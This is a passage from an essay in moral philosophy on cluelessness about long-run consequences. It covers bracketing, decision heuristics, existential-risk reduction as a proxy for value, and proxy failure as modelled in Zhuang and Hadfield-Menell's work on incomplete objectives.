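Bracketing requires no estimate of b. Kollin and colleagues offer it as an alternative to standard consequentialism, and they develop two versions.

In *bottom-up* bracketing, the agent first compares two options for each beneficiary separately. If one option is better for a beneficiary on some probability functions and the other is better on others, the agent sets that beneficiary aside. The agent then adds up the expected value for everyone left. In the donation case, the nets are better for one child and the wish is better, by much less, for the other. Kollin and colleagues say that neither donation is determinately better for future people, so the agent sets future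 people aside and buys the nets.

Their figures don't quite produce this result. If the probability of depletion is 0.3 with the wish and 0.3 to 0.8 with the nets, the nets are never better for future people and usually worse, so the agent can't set future people aside and the comparison remains unsettled. The example works if the nets might also make depletion less likely, perhaps because a larger population invents ways to save resources. If the range for the nets is 0.2 to 0.8, their value for future people runs from 20 to −70, compared with 5 for the wish, and the agent can set future people aside.

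Bottom-up bracketing has a worse problem. Kollin and colleagues illustrate it with a case in which two options affect three people, and the results depend on an event whose probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Option | Values if the event happens | Total | Values if it doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 10, 0 | 11 | 1, 0, 10 | 11 |
| Y | 0, 0, 20 | 20 | 0, 20, 0 | 20 |

The first person gets 1 unit from X and nothing from Y. The second does better with X only if the event's probability is above 2/3, and the third only if it is below 1/3. Under bottom-up bracketing, one ignores the second and third people and chooses X because it is better for the first, although Y produces 20 units and X only 11 whether or not the event occurs.

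Another competition entry defended this choice on the grounds that all reasons to do good come from individual people, and that only the first person could object to the agent's decision, since neither of the others has a settled interest in Y. But the agent knows for certain that X will do less good overall, so someone who chooses X is no longer aiming at total value, even indirectly.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer *top-down* bracketing, in which the agent considers groups of beneficiaries. A group is settled if no two probability functions rank the options in opposite ways for the group's total. The agent finds every settled group that isn't part of a larger settled group. If at least one of these groups does better with an option and none does worse, the agent should choose that option. In the case of X and Y, all three people together form a settled group, so the agent chooses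 Y. In the donation case with the wider range of probabilities, the largest settled group is the two children, so the agent buys the nets.

Top-down bracketing aims at total value, as standard consequentialism does, whenever the options can be compared on total value. It aims at the value for some of the beneficiaries only when they can't. It departs from consequentialism much less than the bottom-up version does, but the donor still has no reason to expect that buying the nets will do more good in total.

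The verdict can also depend on where a range of probabilities ends. If the lowest reasonable probability of depletion given the nets is 0.2, both kinds of bracketing recommend the nets. If it is 0.3, neither gives a verdict, and if it is 0.4, both recommend the wish. A donor probably cannot say whether the lower limit should be 0.29 or 0.3, but that difference determines whether bracketing recommends the nets.

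The main dispute is over whether unclear effects should count for nothing. Brian Hedden, discussing a related principle, argued that when it is unclear which option is better for someone, the reasons on each side don't exactly balance, so a small benefit to someone else needn't decide the choice. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes a way of weighing reasons that they reject. They argue mainly that bracketing fits common sense in cases like the nets. This gives bracketing some support, but a consequentialist who cares about future people has reason to worry about a possible loss of 70 units even when the direction of the effect is unclear.

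### Choices that go in a circle

Both kinds of bracketing can rank options in a circle. Suppose a charity is choosing between three projects that affect two people, and again the probability of some event could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Project | Values if the event happens | Values if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Q | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| R | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

When the charity compares P with Q, it can't tell which is better for the second person, so it decides by the effect on the first person and prefers P. It prefers Q to R for the same reason. But on every probability function, R is better than P for the second person by at least 8 units, and this gain outweighs the first person's loss of 2. The charity therefore prefers P to Q, Q to R, and R to P. Its preferences are circular because it sets aside the effects on the second person in the first two comparisons but not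 in the third.

If all three projects are available at once, each is worse than one of the others, so a rule against choosing anything worse than an alternative would forbid all of them. Kollin and colleagues suggest a weaker rule, which excludes an option only if some other option beats it and everything it beats. This rule permits P, Q and R but excludes a project that is just like P except slightly worse for both people.

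A more serious objection is that someone could exploit the circle to make the charity give up value for nothing, which philosophers call a value pump. Suppose the charity has already chosen P, and an adviser offers to replace it with P−, the slightly worse version. If the charity refuses, it will get a chance to switch to Q, and if it refuses that, a chance to switch to R. The charity reasons backwards. At the last offer it would switch to R, which beats P. The second offer is therefore a choice between Q and R, and the charity would take Q. So refusing P− now will lead to Q. But P− beats Q, so the charity accepts P−, even though it could have kept P by refusing every offer.

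Kollin and colleagues reply that the charity should compare whole sequences of choices, and should use standard consequentialism to rule some out before applying bracketing. This rules out keeping P to the end, because at the last step R has a higher expected total on every probability function. It rules out accepting P− for the same reason, since the charity could reach R instead. Only Q and R remain, and bracketing favours Q. More generally, this procedure never leaves the charity with an option that is clearly worse in total than one it could have kept, so nobody can exploit the charity with a value pump.

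This answers the objection, but the charity ends up with Q, even though P− ranks above Q under bracketing when only those two are compared. Most real choices are part of a longer series, so the pairwise rankings are less informative than they seemed. A donor who knows that nets rank above a wish under bracketing doesn't yet know whether to buy nets when other opportunities are coming.

### Whose value to bracket

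An agent has to decide what counts as one beneficiary before setting any aside. Suppose the second and third people in the case of X and Y live together, and the agent counts their household as one beneficiary. The household gets 10 units from X and 20 from Y whatever happens. Bottom-up bracketing now includes the household and chooses Y, although the effects on each person are the same as before.

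Counting each person separately causes trouble for the top-down version too, because acts change who is born. If never existing has a value of 0, buying nets is better for every happy person who will be born only if the donor buys them, and granting the wish is better for every happy person who will be born only if the donor grants it. The donor could form one large settled group that includes the first set of people and another that includes the second. The two groups would favour different donations, so bracketing would give no verdict.

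Kollin and colleagues suggest that the units might instead be regions of space and time. An agent who cannot tell whether buying nets would make life in one city in the year 2500 better or worse can then set that region aside without asking who will live there. This makes bracketing more useful, but regions have no well-being of their own, and it is hard to see why a consequentialist should assess effects region by region.

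DiGiovanni raised a similar worry about effects, that the choice of which ones to leave out would determine the answer. A donor might say that the nets will save lives and that all their other effects are unclear. But the donor could equally pick one possible future with an astronomical number of happy lives, say that the nets make it less likely by raising the risk of extinction, and call everything else unclear.

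*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, another competition entry, replies that the donor can't give that future a meaningful probability and so should leave it out. On this view, effects that nobody can anticipate can't give anyone a reason to choose, any more than events that nobody can influence. The donor remains impartial because they leave these effects out only for lack of knowledge. The essay compares this to the problem of induction, that nobody can prove the future will resemble the past. If the world has no patterns that people can learn, no method of reasoning will help them, so they may as well assume that it has some.

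This argument works well for effects that nobody has thought of. It is less convincing for population growth, where the donor has evidence on both sides but no way to weigh it. A donor who leaves out that evidence ignores things they know, which is harder to defend than ignoring things nobody could know.

### Information that bracketing undervalues

*The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* recommends that people keep trying to learn about the effects they leave out. Bracketing doesn't always support this, as Kollin and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a study would show whether the probability of depletion if the donor buys nets is 0.2 or 0.8, and paying for it would take 1 unit from whichever child the donor then helps. If the study finds 0.8, the donor will grant the wish and the total will be 5 units instead of −60, a gain of 65. If it finds 0.2, the donor will buy nets anyway and will have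 wasted 1 unit. So the study is worthwhile in expectation if the chance of finding 0.8 exceeds 1 in 66, about 1.5%.

But a donor whose range runs from 0.2 to 0.8 can't rule out that the chance is 0, so the comparison of totals is unsettled. The two children do better in expectation if the donor skips the study, while future people do better if the donor pays for it. Top-down bracketing can't choose between these groups, so it permits the donor to skip a study that costs 1 unit and might prevent a loss of 65. A rule for such cases might help, but it would have to give some weight to the future effects that bracketing was supposed to set aside.

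### Bracketing moral theories

DiGiovanni has extended bracketing to uncertainty about which moral view is correct. He starts from the worry that a clueless consequentialist can't even condemn kicking a puppy, since the kick might have good effects in the distant future. Giving some weight to other moral views doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 10% to a view on which refraining is better by 10 units, and 90% to a consequentialist view on which the difference could be anything from −100 to 100. If the two views use the same scale, the weighted average runs from −89 to 91, so the agent still can't tell whether refraining is better.

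DiGiovanni proposes that the agent look for the largest sets of moral views whose combined verdict is settled. In this case, the agent sets aside the consequentialist view and follows the other view, which forbids the kick. When every view has a settled verdict, the agent can still weigh them by how much is at stake according to each.

The problem of grouping also arises here, because an agent can count moral views in different ways. DiGiovanni describes an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a product and must choose between telling the press and reporting it internally. If she counts virtue ethics as one view, both choices are permissible. But if she splits it into a version that stresses honesty and one that stresses loyalty, and divides consequentialism in a similar way, only one choice is permissible.

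Extending bracketing to moral views also changes what guides the agent. Someone who spares the puppy on these grounds is guided by a non-consequentialist view, or by a version of consequentialism that already leaves out distant effects. The extension therefore doesn't help an agent who has no doubts about standard consequentialism.

### Heuristics for everyday choices

*Heuristics for clueless agents* (Thorstad and Mogensen 2020) begins with a small decision, whether to get up early or sleep in. Getting up early might make someone more productive, and there is a very slim chance that the extra work will influence people for centuries. If possible long-run effects make up most of the expected value of ordinary acts, two problems follow. The first is paralysis, because it is unclear how a rational person should choose. The second is that choosing rationally seems to require far too much thought,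 since no one could model how a lie-in would affect the rest of human history in the time available to decide.

Thorstad and Mogensen reject several simple solutions. Gathering evidence takes even more effort and itself has unknown long-run effects. Ignoring very small probabilities doesn't help, because people can't tell whether the relevant probabilities fall below any sensible threshold. Decision rules for credal sets also do badly when beliefs are this indefinite. One permits any act that is best on at least one probability function in the set, so it would let a person skip work and spend the day poisoning pigeons in the park.

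Their own solution distinguishes substantive rationality, which concerns what to do, from procedural rationality, which concerns how to decide. They think people often know how to decide even when they can't tell which option is best. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models, including models of the long-run effects of projects meant to influence the distant future. Someone with $500 should, if possible, let a better-informed organisation decide, and otherwise do a quick version of the same research. Someone lying in bed should gather no evidence and choose quickly based on the short-term effects.

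Thorstad and Mogensen argue that a procedure can lead to the right choice without being a good one. In their example, Frank buys the shares that his evidence supports, but only because mysterious voices tell him to, so he makes a rational choice in an irrational way. A procedure also isn't rational just because it would be rational to adopt it. In a case from Parfit, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man might sensibly make himself temporarily mad so that threats no longer work on him, but his decisions while mad would still be irrational.

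A heuristic, in their sense, is a procedure that uses only some of the available information and processes it by a simple rule. Besides saving effort, it can be more accurate than a fuller analysis, as in some of the tests of simple rules in finance and psychology. Thorstad and Mogensen explain the gain in accuracy with a standard result in statistics:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

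Bias is a model's tendency to be wrong in a consistent direction, and variance is how much its predictions change when fitted to different data. Suppose an analyst wants to predict how many miles a car will last. Adding the driver's weight to the model barely reduces bias, but it raises variance because the model can fit one more accidental pattern in the data. Average squared error is the sum of squared bias, variance and irreducible error. A detailed model with a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9 adds 10 to the irreducible error, while a simple model with a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1 adds only 5.

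These arguments favour heuristics when the stakes are too low to justify much thought, when the options aren't designed to influence the distant future, and when the extra information is weak or the data are too few to support a complex model. The choice of when to get up meets all these conditions. A billion-dollar donation justifies much more thought, although data on its long-run effects may be just as scarce.

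Institutions use heuristics too. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, applies the idea to methods such as robust decision-making, in which planners look for policies that do acceptably well in many plausible futures. They leave out some relevant information and skip some inferences to concentrate on what matters most.

*Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?* raises the main objection, which is that the success of simple rules in the face of surprises may not carry over to an act's effects on the whole future. People may have seen such success, as when following common-sense morality leads to unexpectedly good results, but only over short periods and on a small scale.

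Expected error depends on both variance and bias. Estimates of long-run effects have a high variance, since careful people with the same evidence reach opposite conclusions. Ignoring those effects removes this variance but may add a large bias. Statisticians who predict how long a car will last can compare the two errors by checking their predictions against cars that have worn out, but nobody can check how well a heuristic will work over the next thousand years.

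Heuristics therefore solve the problem of excessive demands better than the problem of paralysis. A person who spends five seconds deciding when to get up saves a lot of effort, and has no reason to think a week of modelling would have led to a better choice. This justifies not building the model, but it doesn't show that choosing by short-term effects will do more total good than tossing a coin.

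Thorstad and Mogensen could reply that a procedure can be rational without any evidence that it leads to more total value, since they don't think procedural rationality reduces to substantive rationality. The quick decision would then be rational, but consequentialists usually want their procedures to promote the good. If they have no evidence about whether a heuristic increases total value, they need another reason to decide by short-term effects, such as believing that b is above −1 or accepting bracketing.

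## Reducing existential risk as a stand-in for long-run value

A donor who doesn't want to ignore the distant future, but can't estimate everything that might happen in it, can aim at one feature of it that matters a great deal and seems easier to judge. The best-known proposal, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is to aim to avoid any catastrophe that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

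In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy most of its potential for good. Extinction is the obvious example, but the definition also covers cases where humanity survives a collapse and never recovers, or develops advanced technology and uses it so badly that only a small part of the possible value results.

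Reducing existential risk is a proxy that already includes some judgments of value. Recognizing extinction doesn't require a theory of value, but calling a rich and technologically advanced world an existential catastrophe requires judging how good it is compared with what was possible. Greaves's *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe* (2024) discusses whether to define such a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value. Applying the expected-value definition requires the same estimates that the proxy was meant to replace.

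Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, compares using the proxy to playing chess. Nobody can work out every continuation to the end of the game, so players look some moves ahead and score the resulting positions by simple features, such as how many pieces they have and how safe the king is. A position that scores well usually makes winning more likely, though it doesn't guarantee a win.

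### From expected utility to a maxim

Bostrom's argument, first published in 2003, begins with the observation that stars are giving off energy an advanced civilisation could use to support good lives. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. This seems to imply that utilitarians should speed up technology as much as they can.

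Bostrom replied that whether humanity settles the galaxies matters far more than when. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could change the date of settlement by decades at most. If the future would produce value at a steady rate for a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth as much as settling 10 million years sooner. He concluded that utilitarians could simplify "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" to "Minimize existential risk!"

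Bostrom later restated the maxim as "maxipok", the rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb at best, since people have other moral aims. Maxipok differs from choosing the act with the best worst-case outcome. Some risk of extinction always remains, so that rule would have people act as if extinction were coming.

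The argument depends on the future being vast. If Earth could support a billion people for another billion years, about 10¹⁶ people would live, and lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation. But a future this long is likely only if the risk falls. Suppose every century carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity would then survive an expected 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4 more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one. Bostrom thinks the risk will eventually fall, because no disaster on one planet could kill everyone once people have self-sustaining colonies in space. That is plausible, but nobody has experience of such a civilisation.

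The argument also requires that survival be good in expectation and that there be few other ways to improve the future by a similar amount. Critics have questioned both assumptions.

### Survival and quality

In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill and Philip Trammell treat the value of the future as the product of two factors. The first is the chance that humanity survives this century without a catastrophe that makes the future nearly worthless. The second, which we can call quality, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. They illustrate the model with a survival chance of 0.8 and a quality of 0.1.

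| Change | Survival | Quality | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.080 |
| Two more points of survival | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.082 |
| Two more points of quality | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.096 |
| Four more points of survival, one less of quality | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.0756 |

With a 20% risk to survival and quality at 10%, raising quality by two percentage points adds eight times as much expected value as raising the chance of survival by two points. Eliminating the risk would raise the expected value to only 0.1, the same as raising quality to 12.5%.

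The huge numbers in Bostrom's argument don't affect this comparison, because a larger future makes both factors more valuable. Beckstead made a similar objection in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He accepted that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but argued that this doesn't favour reducing existential risk over other ways of shaping the future.

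In this model, ranking acts by the chance of survival gives the same order as ranking them by expected value if quality is positive and none of the acts changes it. The rankings can also agree if the acts that most improve the chance of survival also improve quality. They differ when an act raises the chance of survival but lowers quality enough to outweigh the gain, as in the last row of the table. If quality is negative, raising the chance of survival without changing quality lowers expected value.

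Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, gives an example in which the proxy misleads. Governments could form a strong world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from terrorists' biological weapons, but would also make authoritarian control permanent and reduce the value of the future by 5%. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, its expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it, yet following maxipok would mean choosing the world government. That choice would have the higher expected value only if the extinction risk it eliminated were above 5%.

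Survival and quality may also be linked. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a quality of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with a quality of 1% and a 38% risk. The average quality is 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that the world is badly run is 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02), or 95%. The future they save then has an expected quality of only 1.9%. MacAskill and Trammell think such a link is likely, though they admit it could go in the opposite direction.

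### Can people change the quality of the future?

Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. In the model, a quality of 0.1 might mean that surviving humanity is sure to achieve a tenth of what it could, or that it has a one-in-ten chance of a nearly ideal future and a nine-in-ten chance of a nearly worthless one. In the second case, the nearly worthless futures are also existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition, so the chance of avoiding one is 0.08, not the 0.8 chance of survival. Making a great future more likely would then itself reduce existential risk.

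MacAskill and Assadi examine several reasons to expect such a sharp division. One is that any reasonably good civilisation might gradually improve until it was close to ideal. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments.

Another reason is that value might have a fairly low upper limit, so that most surviving civilisations would come close to it. But value doesn't seem to have a lower limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then vary enormously in how bad they are, and a small chance of the worst ones could make survival bad in expectation.

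A third possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than almost any other, so that only futures devoted to it would have much value. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but point out that groups with different values might divide the resources of space. The share used in the best way could then be anywhere from 0 to 100%. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of their paper, objected that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out. Most futures would then be about equally good, and the average would be hard to change. So the argument is strongest if a few groups control most of the resources.

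Even if the quality of the future varies, people today can improve it only if their influence lasts. *Beyond Maxipok* explains why survival may be special. Few effects are predictable beyond about a thousand years, but extinction is permanent, so people can foresee an effect of preventing it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that other things could become permanent too. For example, advanced AI could copy itself exactly and enforce a constitution indefinitely, and groups that settle distant stars might be able to defend them forever. They think some permanent arrangement is at least as likely to arise this century as extinction.

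These possibilities show that quality might matter as much as survival, but not that anyone knows how to improve it. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view. MacAskill and Trammell guess that work on quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on survival, but also 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. On their figures, completely solving the problem of low quality would add 36 times as much value as removing all existential risk. But their guess about tractability alone spans a factor of ten, so this advantage could easily disappear if that guess is too optimistic.

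MacAskill also suggests an intermediate goal rather than estimating the value of the whole future directly. His goal is "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. It would probably have very low existential risk, many competing moral views and careful ways of making major decisions. *Beyond Maxipok* similarly recommends working towards good collective reflection, but warns that it is too early to commit to a particular version. These critics of maxipok would therefore still use proxies, but would add other intermediate goals to survival.

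### If the future may not be good

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues that people may have no idea whether the distant future will contain more good than bad. Economic and political forecasts become unreliable within decades, and often within years, while the arguments for reducing existential risk assume that lives will be good on average for millions of years. If people have no idea, it argues, they should treat every possible utopia as exactly as likely as an equally extreme dystopia. The expected value of the distant future is then zero, and preventing extinction is valuable only for the people it would have killed.

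The paper applies this to a proposal by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie to spend $250 billion on healthcare systems, which they assumed would reduce the existential risk from biological threats this century by 1% of its current level. They also assumed that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ future life-years. On one of their models, the programme would cost $18 to $50 per life-year saved, compared with about $100 for GiveWell's top global health charities.

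If only the 8 billion people now alive count, and each would lose 50 years, the loss is 4 × 10¹¹ life-years. This is 25,000 times smaller than the earlier figure, so the cost should rise to between about $450,000 and $1.25 million per life-year. *Axiological Cluelessness* gives only $4,509 to $12,626. Its figures match the formula only if one enters 99%, the share of the risk that would remain, instead of 1%, the share that the programme would remove. Correcting this mistake makes the health charities look even better by comparison.

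The correction also affects the paper's more reassuring result, which is that the programme beats the charities on most estimates if there is just a 50.1% chance that the life-years saved will be more good than bad. Suppose the future is either good or equally bad, and *p* is the chance that it is good. The expected benefit is then 2*p* − 1 times the original one. When *p* is 50.1%, the benefit falls to 0.2% of the original, so $18 per life-year becomes $9,000. To keep the cost below $100, *p* has to be above 59% for the $18 estimate and above 75% for the $50 one. If the future could hold vastly more than 10¹⁶ life-years, a chance only slightly above 50% would be enough.

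Complete ignorance is a strong assumption, though, because people generally try to make their lives better, which is some reason to expect more good than bad. *Axiological Cluelessness* replies that future animals or digital minds might suffer on a huge scale, and that natural selection can favour painful feelings. Since there are reasons on both sides, as in complex cluelessness, an agent who uses a credal set may find the expected value of survival indeterminate instead of zero.

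Bostrom offers another reason to preserve humanity even if nobody yet knows what is valuable. Later generations may understand value better, and they can act on what they learn only if they exist and still have good options. This is a strong reason to avoid irreversible choices. But it supports survival only to the extent that later generations are likely to use their knowledge well, and MacAskill and Assadi's dictator is an example of someone who wouldn't.

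### The advantages of a single goal

One commenter on *Against Maxipok* argued that maxipok, as a rule of thumb, should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might adopt. Even if some acts would do more good than those maxipok recommends, people who set out to improve the quality of the future might not find them.

Survival is also easier to agree on. Another commenter pointed out that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would struggle to agree on which values or institutions to make permanent. Agreeing to avoid extinction could do more good than pursuing a better goal that each country interpreted differently.

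A clear goal can also make it harder for people to fool themselves. Bostrom warns against wasting scarce altruism on "feel-good projects". Someone who aims at "a better future" can probably convince themselves that their favourite project contributes to it, but they would find it harder to explain how an arts festival makes extinction less likely. This advantage is greatest when the goal is only to prevent extinction. If the goal also includes avoiding deeply flawed futures, people can count whatever they dislike as a catastrophe.

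*What consequences?*, an essay on cluelessness, grants that reducing existential risk provides a clear standard for comparing projects. But people may be unable to tell which projects reduce it. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could limit global warming. Publicizing the idea might lead to a treaty on its safe use or encourage a government to try it recklessly. It is hard to tell whether publicity would raise or lower the risk.

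Bostrom describes the same difficulty with nanotechnology, or engineering at a tiny scale. It might enable terrible weapons, which is a reason not to fund it. But if responsible people hold back, irresponsible ones may develop it first. If the responsible people are already ahead, extra funding only shortens the time to prepare. Yet serious preparation may not begin until a large project does, so perhaps the project should start at once. Each consideration reverses the previous conclusion, and Bostrom sees no clear reason to think the last one he considers is final. Most of these arguments are about existential risk, so adopting its reduction as a proxy doesn't settle them.

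Feedback is also scarce. A century without a catastrophe looks much the same whether the risk was 1% or 20%, so people can't tell from the results which programmes reduced the risk. In *Announcing*, the call for entries to the competition on DiGiovanni's argument, Tremlett and Aldred (2026) asked whether work on survival and work on better futures might both be "bankrupt" for reasons like these.

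The uncertainty is more severe for some projects than for others. A stockpile of protective equipment would probably reduce deaths in a pandemic, and it is hard to see how it could make extinction more likely. Someone willing to assume that survival is good can judge the stockpile worthwhile without predicting how people will live in a million years.

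## When maximising a simplified measure lowers value

People who try to reduce existential risk rarely find out whether they have succeeded. Many other people choose goals they can measure. Schools use test scores, governments use national income, and health officials can use the number of days between referral and treatment. These figures arrive regularly and anyone can check them. But a measure that tracks value in ordinary conditions may stop tracking it when people try to maximise it.

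In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control something. Goodhart's law now usually takes a broader form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For instance, if schools are under pressure to raise test scores, teachers may "teach to the test", making the scores a worse measure of pupils' learning. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) compares similar cases in economics, academia, machine learning and ecology, and calls them proxy failure.

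A proxy can become less accurate without doing any harm. If teaching to the test raises scores by ten points and pupils learn slightly more than before, the scores overstate the improvement, but the pupils are still better off. The proxy failure that matters to consequentialists is worse, because maximising the proxy eventually lowers the value it stood for, as it would if teaching to the test led pupils to learn less than before.

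### Metrics that replace values

People may also forget why they adopted a measure. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who planned a long European holiday with two friends and looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners. The friends wore Fitbits, which count steps. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goals. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

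Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for cases where someone's values are rich or still forming, they encounter a simplified version of those values, and the simplified version comes to dominate their decisions. One of his examples is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that before the ranking existed, schools pursued different missions, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal career. Afterwards, most applicants simply tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Many administrators also chased the ranking, but some may have done so only because they would lose donations and applicants if their school fell. Nguyen counts the applicants as the clear case of value capture, because the ranking changed what they cared about.

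Someone who counts steps to get healthier, and stops every few months to ask whether they feel better, isn't captured. Like Juan, who would change his life if he stopped thinking it defensible, this person would drop the proxy if it stopped serving its purpose. But Nguyen has heard many people say that they began this way and realised years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. Consequentialists who rely on proxies usually assume that the agent will notice when a proxy stops working, so these reports are a problem for them.

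Nguyen thinks value capture does harm because people flourish when they adjust their values to their own character and circumstances. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He was much happier once he aimed to climb gracefully. Large institutions can't offer values adjusted to each person, since they need figures that mean the same thing everywhere. In medieval England, people measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only people with local knowledge could apply the measure. An acre is a worse measure of what land is worth to a family, but a distant official can use it. Nguyen therefore doubts that better metrics would solve the problem.

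The essay *Is "Value Capture" a Convincing Objection to Gamification?* replies that people can reflect on a metric when they adopt it, much as someone might decide once to eat the same breakfast every day. It suggests that this is harmless if they adopt the metric willingly and occasionally check that their reasons still hold. But Nguyen can agree, since he doesn't count people as captured if they make such checks and act on them.

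A stronger criticism is that capture itself can do good. *The Value of Value Capture* offers some grounds for optimism about using game-like scores to improve fitness or share housework more fairly. Nguyen accepts that capture isn't always wrong and can help people overcome weakness of will. Someone obsessed with step counts may be healthier than someone with a subtle idea of health who never exercises. To judge a case of capture, a consequentialist needs to know whether pursuing the metric raises or lowers value.

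### A model with two features

In the forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees with Nguyen that metrics distort people's values, but points out that they also let people make decisions when their true values are too complicated to measure. He therefore asks under what conditions maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

He starts from a model in research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model what happens when designers give a system a goal that leaves out some of the things they care about. The model applies equally to a person, a charity or a government, because it doesn't require the maximiser to be a machine.

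In the model, a state of the world consists of *n* numbers, one for each feature that matters, such as happiness or beauty. *True utility* is how good a state is, given all *n* features. *Proxy utility* depends on only some of them, and the rest are *unmentioned features*. Every state has a cost, and limited resources cap that cost. The *feasible states* are those within the cap in which every feature is at or above its minimum. Raising one feature while holding the others fixed increases the cost, as well as any utility that depends on that feature.

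In Neth's example there are two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the cost limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best feasible state has equal amounts of each. Then 2^x = 2^y = 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and true utility is about 6.64.

Suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so the agent maximises happiness alone. Happiness is highest when beauty is 0. Then 2^x = 19, so x and true utility are both about 4.25. An agent who started at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6, has lost about 1.75 units, while one who started at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4, has gained about 0.25.

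An agent at (3, 3) has some resources left, so it can raise happiness to 3.58 without giving up any beauty. Beyond that, it can only gain happiness by giving up beauty, and this trade causes the loss.

| Beauty | Highest feasible happiness | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Giving up the first unit of beauty adds 0.42 units of happiness, the next adds 0.17, and the last only 0.08. An agent who valued both would stop early, but one who maximises happiness alone will give up any amount of beauty for any gain in happiness.

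### Why unmentioned features fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, if an agent keeps improving a proxy until it settles at a feasible maximum, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value.

To prove this, suppose the agent has settled on a state in which some beauty remains. Reducing beauty slightly would free resources without affecting the proxy. The agent could spend those resources on a little more happiness, which would raise the proxy. So the original state didn't maximise the proxy.

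Maximising a simplified measure can lower value even when the agent neither dislikes beauty nor cheats. An honest official could lower the average wait by shortening every appointment to fit in more patients, but each patient would then get worse care. In Neth's example, a university department maximises its number of publications. Its research improves at first, but later its members save time by publishing variations of the same paper, so the count goes up while the research gets worse.

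Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, true utility rises, levels off and then falls, as it does when the proxy includes any other pair of features. The best feasible state has 5 units of each feature, which gives a true utility of 20. If no feature can fall below 0, maximising the proxy gives about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement quality and no variety or community well-being, so true utility is about 14.1.

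The theorem depends on the assumption that letting an unmentioned feature decline always frees resources for the proxy, but this is often false. Someone who walks more to raise their step count will usually strengthen their heart, and couldn't take more steps by weakening it. Here the proxy and the unmentioned feature rise together, though they may start to compete at higher levels, for example when someone keeps walking on injured knees.

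Whether features compete also matters to someone who aims only to maximise humanity's chance of survival, a measure that leaves out the quality of the future. If safety always came at the expense of quality, this person would eventually accept a nearly worthless future in return for a tiny gain in safety. But if well-run societies are less likely to suffer catastrophes, improving quality may be one of the best ways to raise the chance of survival.

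### When is the result bad?

The theorem doesn't imply that the final state is worse than the first, or even that a better state is possible. To show that maximising the proxy is bad, one also needs to show that it is bad for the features the proxy leaves out to be at their lowest.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that reach that level and stay within the cost limit is closed and bounded, ignoring the lowest possible values of the features. Roughly, a state cannot keep changing in the same direction for ever without exceeding the cost limit or falling below the chosen level of utility.

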